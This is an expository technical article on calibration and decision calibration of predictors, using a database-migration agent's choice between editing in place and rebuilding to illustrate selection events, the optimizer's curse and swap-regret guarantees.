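# Decision calibration and multicalibration relative to an agent's own selection rule

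## Predictions, decision rules and what calibration promises

A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 60% probability happen 60% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she uses. The idea developed in weather forecasting, and *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) cites a 1982 paper by the statistician Dawid for it. Machine learning researchers adopted the idea because trained models now produce many probabilities that people or other programs act on.

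An agent that uses predictions to make choices needs them to be right in the cases where they led it to a particular choice, and those cases are not a random sample. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced decision calibration, a guarantee aimed at such choices. Multicalibration, introduced in 2018, requires calibration within each of many groups of cases at once.

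### An agent with two ways to do a task

A software agent has to change the layout of a database. It can edit the database in place (action A), or it can build a new one from a copy and switch over (action B). Either action may lose data. An action is safe in a given case if it would lose no data in that case.

Each case has features x, such as the size of the database and the number of people writing to it. The outcome is a pair y = (y_A, y_B), where y_A is 1 if editing in place would be safe and 0 otherwise, and y_B is the same for rebuilding. Both actions may be safe in a case, or neither, so their probabilities of being safe need not add up to 1. The agent observes only the half of the pair for the action it took. A predictor is a function p that maps the features to a predicted outcome, here a pair of probabilities. If p(x) = (0.8, 0.6), the predicted probability of being safe is 80%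 for editing in place and 60% for rebuilding.

The utility u(a, y) is what the agent gets from action a when the outcome is y. Suppose the agent cares only about safety, so that u(A, y) = y_A and u(B, y) = y_B. These utilities are linear in the outcome. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) assumes linear utilities throughout. With linear utilities, an action's average utility over a batch of cases depends only on the average outcome in the batch, so a probability can stand in for an outcome nobody has seen yet.

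A decision rule turns a prediction into an action. It may also use other features of the case. For example, a rule might never rebuild a database with more than a thousand users, whatever the prediction. The most natural rule is the best response, which takes the action that would be best if the prediction were true. For this agent, that means choosing A when p_A(x) is at least p_B(x) and B otherwise.

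An action's selection event is the set of cases in which the decision rule chooses that action. Under the best response, A's selection event is the set of cases with p_A(x) ≥ p_B(x), and B's is the set of remaining cases. Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023) build their method on such events in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*.

Selection events depend on both the decision rule and the predictor. Suppose rebuilding ties up a machine, which lowers the agent's utility for B to y_B − 0.1. The agent then rebuilds only when p_B(x) exceeds p_A(x) by more than 0.1. A case with predictions (0.80, 0.85) moves from B's selection event to A's, even though the predictor has not changed. An agent that hands the job to a person whenever neither probability reaches 0.9 has three actions, and so three selection events.

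### Calibration for a single probability

Take one probability first. Over a year a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 60% on 50 days, and it rains on 30 of them. She puts it at 10% on 200 days, and it rains on 20. At those two values her forecasts match the frequencies exactly. (Exact agreement is a claim about long-run frequencies; in a sample of 50 days, 27 wet ones or 33 would be no cause for complaint.)

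Written out, with y equal to 1 for rain and 0 for none, a predictor p is calibrated if

E[y | p(x) = v] = v for every value v that p takes.

Calibration pools all the cases that share a prediction and compares their average outcome with the predicted value. It doesn't test the prediction for any single day. Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that one forecaster could put a day at 60% and another could put it at 30%, and both could be calibrated, because they pool that day with different ones.

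Real predictors miss the mark by some amount, and the usual measure of the miss is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It takes the size of the bias at each prediction value and averages these sizes, weighting each value by how often the predictor uses it. Suppose a predictor of the safety of editing in place uses three values over 100 cases:

| Predicted chance of safety | Cases | Safe cases expected | Safe cases observed | Gap |
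|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 35 | 30 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 27 | 27 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 7 over 100 cases, so the ECE is 0.07. The bias is 0.1 at the first two values, where the predictor is too low at 0.5 and too high at 0.7, and zero at the third. The ECE ignores signs, so the two errors do not offset each other. They partly offset in a cruder check that compares totals, because the predictions add up to 72 safe cases and there are 69, a difference of 0.03 per case.

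An ECE of zero means perfect calibration, but a predictor can have a large ECE and still be almost identical to a perfectly calibrated one. Gopalan and Hu give an example with two equally common cases, one whose outcome is always 0 and one whose outcome is always 1. A predictor that gives both cases 0.5 has an ECE of zero. If the first prediction drops to 0.499 and the second rises to 0.501, each prediction is compared with the outcome of its own case alone, and the ECE jumps to 0.499. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) lists this sensitivity to tiny changes as a reason to look for other measures. The common workaround is to group nearby predictions into bins, but the measured ECE then depends on the choice of bins. In the two-case example, it is almost one half with an even number of bins and zero with an odd number.

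Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, notes that when a model chooses among several classes, the usual ECE covers only the probability of the most likely class. A low value doesn't show whether the other probabilities are calibrated, and an agent may well be using those.

### Calibration for a vector of predictions

The database agent compares two predictions, so we need to define calibration for a pair. There are two natural definitions, and the choice between them matters a good deal.

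Full calibration groups cases by their whole prediction vector. Among all cases with prediction (0.8, 0.6), editing in place must be safe in 80% and rebuilding in 60%, and the same must hold for every other vector in use. In symbols, the condition is still E[y | p(x) = v] = v, but v is now a vector. *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (2026) gives a weather example. Each day, a forecaster gives a chance of rain for each of several cities. To check her calibration, one groups the days on which she issued the same set of city forecasts and calculates how often it rained in each city on those days.

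Coordinate-wise calibration considers each action's prediction separately. It requires E[y_A | p_A(x) = s] = s for every value s, and likewise for B. Editing in place must be safe in 80% of all cases where p_A(x) is 0.8, whatever the prediction for B. This pools cases with prediction (0.8, 0.6) and cases with prediction (0.8, 0.9), which full calibration treats separately. If the two groups are equally large and editing in place is safe in 70% of one and 90% of the other, the condition for A still holds at 0.8.

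Full calibration implies coordinate-wise calibration, because merging groups whose predictions match their outcome frequencies preserves the match. The converse is false, as the example with 70% and 90% shows. The two conditions are the same when there is only one probability to predict, which may be why people often write "calibrated" without saying which they mean.

Zhao and colleagues call the full kind distribution calibration, Futami, Huang and Takeuchi (2026) call it canonical calibration in *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions*, and *Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026) calls it auto-calibration. The coordinate-wise kind is usually called classwise calibration, because most authors predict a probability for each of several classes. The term "marginal calibration" is best avoided because it sounds like a synonym for the coordinate-wise kind. In the forecasting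 literature it means a much weaker condition, that the forecasts averaged over all cases agree with the overall frequencies. The 100 cases in the table above fail even that condition, though only by 0.03.

In practice, people can check the coordinate-wise condition but not full calibration, which requires enough cases at every vector the predictor uses. The number of possible vectors grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. If each coordinate is rounded to one of ten values, there are 100 possible vectors for two actions and ten billion for ten actions.

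### The constant forecast

A useless predictor can easily achieve either kind of calibration. Suppose half of the agent's databases are old and quiet, and the other half are busy. On the quiet ones, editing in place is safe in 50% of cases and rebuilding is safe in 90%. On the busy ones, editing in place is safe in 90% of cases, but rebuilding is safe in only 30% because it misses whatever users write in the meantime. Averaged over all cases, editing in place is safe 70% of the time and rebuilding 60%.

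A predictor that ignores the features and always outputs (0.7, 0.6) is fully calibrated, because it makes the same prediction in every case and those values are the averages over all cases. An agent that best responds to this predictor always edits in place and is safe 70% of the time. A second predictor outputs (0.5, 0.9) for quiet databases and (0.9, 0.3) for busy ones. It is also fully calibrated, and it leads the agent to rebuild the quiet databases and edit the busy ones, which is safe 90% of the time.

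So a predictor can be calibrated without being accurate. Both predictors have an ECE of zero, but one leads to data loss three times as often as the other. Gopalan and Hu, Noarov and colleagues, and Simeone all make this point with the constant forecast. At most, calibration can ensure that the agent makes good use of whatever information the predictions carry, which may be none.

### What the agent wants from a prediction

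Within that limit, an agent can reasonably demand two things, and the literature roughly agrees on what they are. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) call them "no regrets" and "no surprises" in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*. Zhao and colleagues use the terms no regret and accurate loss estimation.

One demand is that acting on the prediction should be the best use of it. Write δ for the best response. No other way of turning predictions into actions should do better on average, so that

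E[u(δ(p(x)), y)] ≥ E[u(σ(p(x)), y)] for every function σ from predictions to actions.

If the agent could do better by rebuilding whenever the predictor outputs (0.8, 0.7), it would have to learn what the predictions really mean before using them, which the predictor was supposed to make unnecessary. The comparison covers only rules that use the prediction and no other information. The constant forecast therefore passes, because when the prediction is (0.7, 0.6) in every case, the best such rule is to edit in place.

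The other demand is that the value predicted for the chosen action should be the value obtained:

E[u(δ(p(x)), y)] = E[u(δ(p(x)), p(x))].

For the database agent, the left side is how often the chosen action is actually safe, and the right side is the average predicted safety of the chosen action. The two sides should match separately for edits and for rebuilds, since an overestimate for one action could otherwise offset an underestimate for the other. Zhao and colleagues note that this matters in practice because outcomes often arrive late or never, as when a hospital loses track of its patients, and people then have only the predicted value to plan with.

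Forecasts can meet one of these two demands and fail the other. Hu and Wu describe a forecaster who gives rain a 40% chance on half of all days and a 60% chance on the other half, when the true frequencies are 20% and 80%. Her ECE is 0.2. A listener who scores 1 for carrying an umbrella on a wet day or leaving it on a dry one, and 0 otherwise, takes it at 60% and leaves it at 40%. He would do the same if he knew the true frequencies, so acting on the forecasts is the best use of them. But he expects to be right 60% of the time and is right 80% of the time. If the forecasts and the true frequencies are swapped, he still takes the best action every day, but he expects to be right 80% of the time and is right only 60%. That overestimate would be a more serious problem for an agent deciding whether a job is safe enough to attempt at all. With the original forecasts, a listener who hates getting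 wet and takes the umbrella from 30% upwards carries it every day. He gets the value he expected, because the forecasts and the true frequencies both average 50%. But on the days forecast at 40%, the true chance is only 20%, and he would do better to leave the umbrella at home.

### The belief under examination

Calibration is usually said to rule out such trouble, and a theorem supports this claim. Gopalan and Hu prove that, for a single yes-or-no outcome, if the predictor is calibrated, the best response to its predictions does at least as well as any other function from predictions to actions, whatever the actions and payoffs. They also prove the converse, that a predictor for which this holds in every decision problem must be calibrated. Kiyani and colleagues state the same optimality for vectors of predictions, provided the calibration is full. Gopalan and colleagues add the guarantee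 of no surprises for the single-probability case.

People tend to remember these results without their assumptions. *Panprediction* (2025) states that "calibration is a sufficient condition for decision making", but it is referring to a single probability and to decision makers who take the predictions as true. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) is more guarded and warns that the value of calibrated predictions to a decision maker is "not without assumptions". Someone checks each of a model's probabilities, finds them calibrated, and connects the model to an agent that compares several of them or consults other features of the case before it acts. They believe that calibration, in whichever sense they checked, guarantees for any decision rule both that acting on the predictions is the best use of them and that the chosen action delivers the value predicted for it.

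## Why a calibrated predictor can misjudge the actions it selects

If the predictor is fully calibrated, the utilities are linear in the outcome, and the agent's rule uses only the prediction, then no other rule based only on the prediction beats the best response, and the value predicted for the chosen action is the value the agent gets on average. The proof is short, and each of the failures below breaks one of its steps.

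### What full calibration guarantees

Let σ be any rule that turns a prediction into an action. Gather all the cases in which the prediction is some vector v. The rule takes the same action, σ(v), in every one of them. With linear utilities, the average utility of that action over the group depends only on the group's average outcome, and under full calibration that average outcome is v. So

E[u(σ(p(x)), y) | p(x) = v] = u(σ(v), E[y | p(x) = v]) = u(σ(v), v).

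The last expression is the utility the agent would have predicted. Averaging over all values of v gives

E[u(σ(p(x)), y)] = E[u(σ(p(x)), p(x))],

which means that the predicted value is right for every rule of this kind, even a foolish one. It is also right for edits and rebuilds separately, since each selection event consists of whole groups of cases with the same prediction.

At each v, the best response δ takes the action with the highest u(a, v), so u(δ(v), v) ≥ u(σ(v), v). We have just seen that both sides are actual average utilities as well as predicted ones. Averaging over v shows that δ does at least as well as σ.

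Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, credit the version for a single yes-or-no outcome to Foster and Vohra (1998). They also measure failure by the most an agent could gain from interpreting the predictions differently, which equals what it would gain from replacing each prediction with the outcome's actual frequency when that prediction is made.

Requiring utility to be linear in the outcome doesn't restrict anything when there is one yes-or-no outcome, because each action then has only two possible utilities, and a straight line passes through any two points. With two such outcomes, the requirement can fail. For example, a plan might succeed only if editing in place and rebuilding would both be safe. The prediction (0.5, 0.5) is correct if both are safe half the time and neither is safe otherwise, so that the plan succeeds half the time. It is also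 correct if exactly one is safe in every case, each half the time, so that the plan never succeeds. Predicting the probability that both are safe as a third coordinate makes the utility linear again.

The proof also requires the rule to take the same action throughout each group. Among databases with the prediction (0.8, 0.6), an agent that consults a feature the predictor ignored may edit some and rebuild others. Full calibration doesn't guarantee that the prediction is accurate on average within either part. Multicalibration is the usual solution.

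### Calibration of each action on its own

If the predictor is calibrated only coordinate by coordinate, the average outcome in a group need not be v, and the agent can do worse than it would with no predictions. For example, the agent's databases might fall into four equally common types. Both actions are fairly safe on simple databases and dangerous on tangled ones. Rebuilding is safer on quiet databases, and editing in place is safer on busy ones. Each pair in the table gives the figure for editing first, then the one for rebuilding.

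| Type | Predicted | Actual | Best response | Predicted safety of that action | Actual safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | Edit | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Simple | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.8) | Edit | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Tangled | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.2) | Edit | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Busy | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.4) | Rebuild | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average | | | | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The predictions for editing in place are calibrated. The predictor gives editing a 0.6 probability of being safe on quiet and simple databases, where it is actually safe 40% and 80% of the time, an average of 60%. It gives 0.4 on tangled and busy databases, where the actual rates are 20% and 60%, an average of 40%. The predictions for rebuilding are calibrated in the same way. Each coordinate therefore has an ECE of zero, and plotting the two separately would show nothing wrong.

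Yet the agent expects to be safe 55% of the time and is safe only 45%. If it ignored the predictions and always edited in place, it would be safe 50% of the time. It would reach 55% by reversing the choices it bases on the predictions for quiet and busy databases.

The net overestimate for selected actions comes entirely from those two types. On each, the predictor overestimates one action by 0.2 and underestimates the other by 0.2, so a rule that picks the action with the higher prediction always picks the overestimated one. On simple and tangled databases, the error is the same for both actions, so it can't affect the choice, and the underestimate on the simple ones offsets the overestimate on the tangled ones.

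The coordinate-wise check misses this because it pools cases that the agent treats differently. Among the databases where editing in place has a predicted safety of 0.4, the agent edits the tangled ones, for which 0.4 is too high, and rebuilds the busy ones, for which 0.4 is too low. The two errors cancel in the check, but only the overestimate remains among the databases the agent edits. Across all the databases it edits, the average predicted safety is 0.53 and the actual figure is 0.47. Across those it rebuilds, the figures are 0.6 and 0.4.

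For some rules, coordinate-wise calibration is enough. Suppose the agent edits in place whenever p_A(x) is at least 0.5 and otherwise hands the job to a person. Whether it edits depends only on p_A(x), so it makes the same choice for all inputs with the same p_A(x), and its edits are safe 60% of the time, as predicted. Coordinate-wise calibration may not be enough when the agent compares two predictions. Full calibration would fix this, but for this predictor, a few shifts of the predictions on the selection events are enough.

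### Forecasts close to a threshold

Whether nearly calibrated predictions lead to nearly right decisions depends on what "nearly" means. Hartline and colleagues describe a forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half of all days and a 49.99% chance on the other half. It never rains on the first half and always rains on the second. Like the predictions of 0.499 and 0.501 in the earlier example, her forecasts barely differ from a perfectly calibrated 50%. The distance to calibration is the average gap between a predictor and the nearest perfectly calibrated one, and hers is about 0.01 percentage points.

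The listener who scores 1 for the right choice about his umbrella and 0 for the wrong one takes it when the forecast is above 50%. With these forecasts, he carries it on every dry day and goes without it on every wet one, so his average score is 0. With the constant forecast, it would have been one half.

The ECE does reflect the problem, at 50.01%. Hartline and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Kleinberg and others that a constant times the ECE bounds the loss in any decision with bounded payoffs. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the true frequency differs from the forecast by b. Then each action's expected payoff differs from its predicted payoff by at most b, so the action that looks best can fall short of another by at most 2b. Averaged over all forecasts, the loss is at most twice the ECE. The umbrella example comes close to that limit, since the best use of these forecasts would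 score 1, so the listener loses 1, and twice the ECE is 1.0002.

A threshold does little harm if the bias at each prediction value is small. An agent that picks the wrong action because two predictions were nearly equal loses little, provided both were nearly right. The danger comes from measures that are insensitive to small changes in the prediction. Binned ECE can be one of these, because two nearly equal predictions may fall into the same bin.

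Hartline and colleagues also examine a remedy: adding random noise to the forecasts before anyone acts on them. If the distance to calibration is ε, suitable noise reduces the ECE to the order of √ε, and no method that adjusts each prediction on its own can improve on that order. In this example, √ε is about one percentage point. Noise of that size hides the difference between 50.01% and 49.99%, so the listener is right about half the time, as he would be with the constant forecast.

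### Unbiased estimates and the optimizer's curse

An estimate can also be unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero, without being calibrated. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Their basic example has three options, all worth 0, whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages about 0.85, so the decision maker overestimates the value of the chosen option by about 0.85 on average.

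Write μ for the vector of true values and V for the vector of estimates. The estimates are unbiased in the sense that

E[V_i | μ] = μ_i for every option i.

This condition fixes the truth and averages over the estimates that a study might have produced. Calibration fixes the estimates and averages over the truth, so it would require

E[μ_i | V] = V_i for every option i.

In the example, every estimate is unbiased but none is calibrated. Across all the cases where an estimate is 1.2, the true value averages 0, so the only calibrated prediction is 0. Calibration is the relevant property for a decision maker because she knows the estimates but not the true values.

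The overestimate is not special to normal errors or equal options. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is truly best. Then

V_i − μ_i ≥ V_i − μ_j ≥ V_j − μ_j.

The left inequality holds because j is worth at least as much as i, and the right one because i has the highest estimate. Given the true values, the last expression averages 0 because the estimates are unbiased, so V_i − μ_i averages at least 0.

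The disappointment grows with the number of options. In Smith and Winkler's calculations, which Ben-Haim reprints, it rises from 0.56 with two equal options to 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Suppose an agent has ten rebuilding scripts, each safe 90% of the time, and tests each one 36 times. On average, the script with the best results will have been safe in about 97% of its trials.

Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, though by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and her average disappointment is 0.54. If they are −2, 0 and 2, she picks it 92% of the time and her average disappointment is 0.21. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007), which fixed an error in their simulation. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05, and Ben-Haim's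 notes still use those numbers.

Errors do less harm when the estimates share them. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen option looks half a unit better than it is on average. If the errors always agree, the average overestimate is zero. If they always disagree, one option always looks one unit too good, and the decision maker picks it. The errors disagree for the quiet and busy databases and agree for the simple and tangled ones.

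*The optimizer's curse*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the decision may be good and only the estimate of its value too high. That is true when all the estimates are equally noisy and the options look alike beforehand, but unequal noise makes the choice worse too. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) gives an example with ten boxes of coins, each marked with an estimate of its contents. One box is marked 50, which is exact. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their estimates have large random errors and range from 36 to 60. Whoever takes the box marked 60 gets 45 coins, which is 15 fewer than expected and 5 fewer than the box marked 50 holds.

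### Why a joint posterior removes the curse

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the whole vector of true values, and a model of how the estimates scatter around them. After seeing the estimates V, she uses Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior mean of each option,

m_i = E[μ_i | V],

and chooses the option with the highest posterior mean. The estimates determine which option that is. So given V, the average true value of the chosen option is its posterior mean, and choosing it introduces no bias. In the terms used so far, the vector m is fully calibrated, and the sufficiency proof applies to it.

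Suppose the true values of three options vary independently from one decision to the next, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors have standard deviation 1 as before. Half of the variance in the estimates is noise, so the posterior mean is half the estimate. The highest estimate averages 1.20, while the posterior mean and true value of that option both average 0.60. Because every estimate shrinks by the same factor, the analyst chooses the same option as before, but her expectation of its value is now right on average. In the coin example, the noisy estimates would shrink more than the exact one, so the ranking could change.

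The guarantee holds only on average over true values that follow the prior. If the analyst halves her estimates but all three options are always worth 0, the chosen one still looks 0.42 better than it is. Ben-Haim objects to the method by asking where the analyst would get her probability distributions. She can estimate them from past decisions of the same kind, if she has enough of them. The statistics blog recommends hierarchical models, which estimate both the true values and their spread, though such a model can also be wrong.

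The posterior must also be joint across the options. Suppose the three options always have the same value, and that common value varies between decisions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An analyst who considers each option separately still halves each estimate, and each of her three predictions is calibrated. But the highest prediction, which she selects, exceeds the true value by 0.42 on average, because she has ignored the information about the common value in the other two estimates. The joint posterior gives all three options the same mean, a quarter of the sum of the estimates, and the overestimate disappears. The coordinate-wise failure can therefore occur even when each separate calculation follows Bayes' rule correctly.

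### The winner's curse in experiments and fitted models

Two studies from 2026 examine how the curse affects people who choose treatments from data. They use the older name "winner's curse", which comes from auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize's value.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies randomized experiments whose organizers deploy the treatment with the best average result. It distinguishes two errors in the winner's estimate. The selective winner's curse is the estimate minus the winner's own true mean, and the global winner's curse is the estimate minus the true mean of the best treatment. Suppose two treatments have true means of 10 and 9, and the weaker one wins with an estimate of 11. The selective curse is then 2 and the global curse is 1. The difference between them is the regret, the amount the organizer loses by deploying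 the weaker treatment.

One simulation study compared ways to correct the winning treatment's estimated value when the true means of two treatments differed by 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 standard deviations. When the treatments were equally good, cross-fitting was best at reducing both the selective and the global bias. In cross-fitting, the analyst picks the winner on one part of the data, estimates its value on the rest, then swaps the parts and averages the results. At differences of 0.2 and 0.5, cross-fitting still worked best against the selective bias, but a bootstrap correction, which estimates the bias by resampling the data, worked best against the global bias. At 0.8, the uncorrected estimate did best, presumably because the better treatment then wins almost every time.

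Berman and colleagues found no reason to correct the estimates when the goal is to minimize regret, so the organizer should deploy the treatment with the highest average. A correction changes how well she can expect the winner to perform, but it also makes the estimate more variable. They warn that she may then be unable to tell whether the winner beats the treatment already in use.

Cross-fitting works in such experiments because fresh data give an unbiased estimate of the winner's mean. This does not hold when the values come from a fitted model. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) study this case in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. An analyst fits a model to past records, searches for the policy with the highest predicted value, and reports the improvement the model predicts. Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science*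 and identified 55 papers that estimated a model and then used it to optimize a decision. In 53 of them, the estimated benefit came from a fitted model, and in 35 it came from the same model used to choose the policy. Twenty-five papers defended the practice by citing the model's accuracy, and seven by citing its calibration.

Bastani and colleagues give an example in which neither defence helps. The benefit of a treatment rises in proportion to the dose, from 0 at no dose to 1 at a dose of 0.99, and then falls back to 0 at a dose of 1. A straight line through the origin, fitted to evenly spread doses, has a mean squared error of only about 0.003. But the line is highest at the full dose, so an agent that relies on it gives everyone that dose, where the predicted benefit is 0.995 and the actual benefit is zero. Bastani and colleagues describe such a model as well calibrated. That is only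 roughly true, since its ECE is about 0.01 and nearly all of its serious error is in the top 1% of doses, but few people would reject a model for an ECE of 0.01. Both error measures average over all doses, so they can be small even when the prediction is badly wrong at the one dose the agent gives.

Another of their examples shows why a second sample may not help. In past records covering two locations, almost everyone went to the usual one. A person's outcome depends on a personal trait, not on the location. The analyst uses ridge regression, which keeps coefficients small, and it splits the trait's effect evenly between the trait itself and its combination with the usual location. Predictions for the usual location are right because the two halves add up. For the rare location, the model includes only half the effect, so people with a low value of the trait seem to do better there. The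 model therefore recommends sending them there and predicts a gain that doesn't exist. A new model fitted to new records splits the effect the same way, so it appears to confirm the false gain.

Their largest test simulates the assignment of refugees to American cities, for which two earlier studies had estimated that algorithms could raise employment by 22% to 75%. In the simulation, a refugee's chance of finding work is the average of a personal effect and a location effect, which do not interact. Because every location is filled to capacity, reassigning people changes who finds work but not the expected total, so the true gain from any assignment is zero. They trained three kinds of model on 33,000 simulated refugees, assigned 1,000 others to 43 locations, and evaluated 250 such assignments for each kind of model.

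All three kinds of model predicted false gains. Gradient-boosted trees, which one of the earlier studies used, predicted a gain of around 60%. Refitting the models to resampled data, as the other study had done, reduced the false gain for the trees but left it large. It didn't reduce the false gain for a penalized logistic regression. It removed most of the error for a type of random forest, but not in other versions of the simulation.

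Bastani and colleagues also tried a model-free estimate, which uses only the refugees whose actual location happened to match the proposed one and weights each by how unlikely that match was. This estimate is unbiased, but with 43 locations there were few matches, and it was too noisy to rule out the model's estimate. They consider this intermediate amount of data the most dangerous, because it is enough to fit a model that looks accurate and calibrated but too little to check the policy directly. The simulation doesn't show that the real assignment algorithms fail. After Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to both earlier teams, one of them, Bansak and co-workers, published new model-free estimates in support of the gains in 2026.

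## Decision calibration for rules that use only the prediction

Full calibration requires every prediction vector to match the average outcome over the cases that receive it, which is more than an agent with two or three actions needs. The database agent needs its predictions to be right on average over the cases it edits and, separately, over the cases it rebuilds, which is all that decision calibration requires. The condition depends on the decision rule, so a builder has to write the rule down first.

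### Listing the selection events

Here are the events for four common kinds of rule.

| Rule | Action | Selection event |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Edit | p_A ≥ 0.5 |
| | Hand over to a person | p_A < 0.5 |
| Highest value | Edit | p_A ≥ p_B |
| | Rebuild | p_B > p_A |
| Highest value, with an option to abstain | Edit | p_A ≥ 0.9 and p_A ≥ p_B |
| | Rebuild | p_B ≥ 0.9 and p_B > p_A |
| | Hand over to a person | p_A and p_B both below 0.9 |
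| Best subset of d items | Take exactly the items in S | S has the highest total predicted value of all permitted subsets |

Every case should fall into exactly one event, so the rule must include a way to break ties. There is one event per action, which is manageable for the first three rules, but the subset rule can have as many as 2^d events.

Some agents choose at random but favour actions with higher predicted values. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) handles such agents by weighting each case by the probability that the agent takes the action. If several agents share one predictor, the list must include every agent's events.

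When the rule is the best response and utilities are linear, the events have a simple shape. Write the utility of action a at prediction v as w_a·v + c_a, where w_a is a vector of weights and c_a a constant. The agent prefers a to b when

(w_a − w_b)·v + (c_a − c_b) ≥ 0.

With two predictions, this inequality holds on one side of a straight line, which becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent when there are more predictions. Each such side is called a half-space. Action a is the best response where it beats all K − 1 alternatives, so its region is the overlap of K − 1 half-spaces. For the database agent, the possible predictions form a square, and the diagonal p_A = p_B divides edits from rebuilds. If rebuilding lowers the payoff by 0.1, the line shifts sideways by 0.1. If handing the job to a person is worth 0.9, the agent hands over every case where both predictions are below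 0.9.

Such a region is convex, meaning that the average of any vectors in it is also in it. So if every prediction in a batch favours editing, their average does too.

### Two definitions

Zhao and colleagues define decision calibration by comparing expected losses. Their definition takes a class of loss functions and a class of decision rules. In terms of utilities, it requires

E[u(δ(p(x)), p(x))] = E[u(δ(p(x)), y)]

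for every utility u and every rule δ in the two classes that share a set of actions. The left side is the value one would calculate from the predictions alone, and the right side is the value the agent gets. In the usual version, the rules are the best responses to the utilities in the class. The condition then pairs each utility with its own best response and also with the best responses to all the others.

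Those extra pairings give the "no regret" guarantee. Let δ be the best response for u, and let δ' be the best response for another utility in the class. Then

E[u(δ(p(x)), y)] = E[u(δ(p(x)), p(x))] ≥ E[u(δ'(p(x)), p(x))] = E[u(δ'(p(x)), y)].

The two equalities follow from the definition of decision calibration, and the inequality holds because δ maximizes u at every prediction. An agent therefore never gains by acting as if it had one of the other utilities in the class. Noarov and colleagues later named this property "no type regret".

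The guarantee's usefulness depends on the class. If the class contains only the database agent's own utility, the definition compares the agent's rule with itself and requires only that one overall average be right. Suppose the agent edits half of its databases and rebuilds the other half, and the predicted probability of safety is 0.8 each time. If edits are safe 60% of the time and rebuilds 100%, the overall average is 0.8 and the condition holds, even if rebuilding would have been safe in 70% of the databases the agent edited.

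Noarov and colleagues use a stricter condition, which requires every coordinate of the prediction to be unbiased on every selection event. They state it for a sequence of predictions and let the total bias on an event grow slowly with the number of times the event occurs. Tang and colleagues give the version for a fixed distribution of cases:

E[(y_j − p_j(x)) · 1[δ(p(x)) = a]] = 0 for every action a and every coordinate j,

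where the bracket 1[…] equals 1 when the rule takes action a and 0 otherwise. The bias concerns one coordinate at a time, but the event depends on the whole prediction vector. This is why the predictor for the four types of database fails the condition, although each of its coordinates is calibrated.

The two definitions agree when the class contains every utility on the agent's actions. One such utility equals y_j for action a and zero for every other action. If its predicted and actual values are equal, coordinate j is unbiased on the event that the agent selects a. Zhao and colleagues prove the corresponding result for all losses with K actions, where predictions must be unbiased on the best-response regions of every such loss.

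### What the agent gets from unbiased selection events

Suppose the predictor is unbiased on every selection event of the best response δ, and utilities are linear. Let S_a be the event on which δ takes action a. For any action b, whether or not it is the one taken,

E[u(b, y) | S_a] = u(b, E[y | S_a])

because u is linear in the outcome. Then

u(b, E[y | S_a]) = u(b, E[p(x) | S_a])

because the predictions are unbiased on S_a. By linearity again,

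u(b, E[p(x) | S_a]) = E[u(b, p(x)) | S_a].

So on S_a, the predicted value of every action b is right on average. With b = a, this means the agent gets, on average, the value predicted for the action it takes, separately for edits and for rebuilds. So far δ need not be the best response, and the same result holds for a cautious or foolish rule if the predictor is unbiased on that rule's events.

The best response matters for the comparison with other actions. In every case in S_a, u(a, p(x)) ≥ u(b, p(x)), so the same holds for the averages. Since both predicted averages equal actual ones,

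E[u(a, y) | S_a] ≥ E[u(b, y) | S_a].

Now let φ be any plan for replacing actions, such as "rebuild wherever you edited and edit wherever you rebuilt". Weighting the last inequality by the probability of S_a, with b = φ(a), and adding up over the actions gives

E[u(δ(p(x)), y)] ≥ E[u(φ(δ(p(x))), y)].

The agent has zero swap regret: no plan of this kind would have done better.

Real predictors are never exactly unbiased. Tang and colleagues show that if every bias, weighted by the probability of its event, is at most ε in size, then swap regret is at most 2LKε, where K is the number of actions and L limits how fast utility can change with the prediction. The factor of 2 arises because the proof replaces outcomes with predictions twice on each event, once for the chosen action and once for its substitute. The database agent has L = 1 and K = 2, and with the four types of database every weighted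 bias is 0.05 in size, so the bound is 0.2. The actual swap regret is 0.1, the gain from reversing every choice. The bound is loose because it leaves out the predicted advantage of the chosen actions, which averages 0.1.

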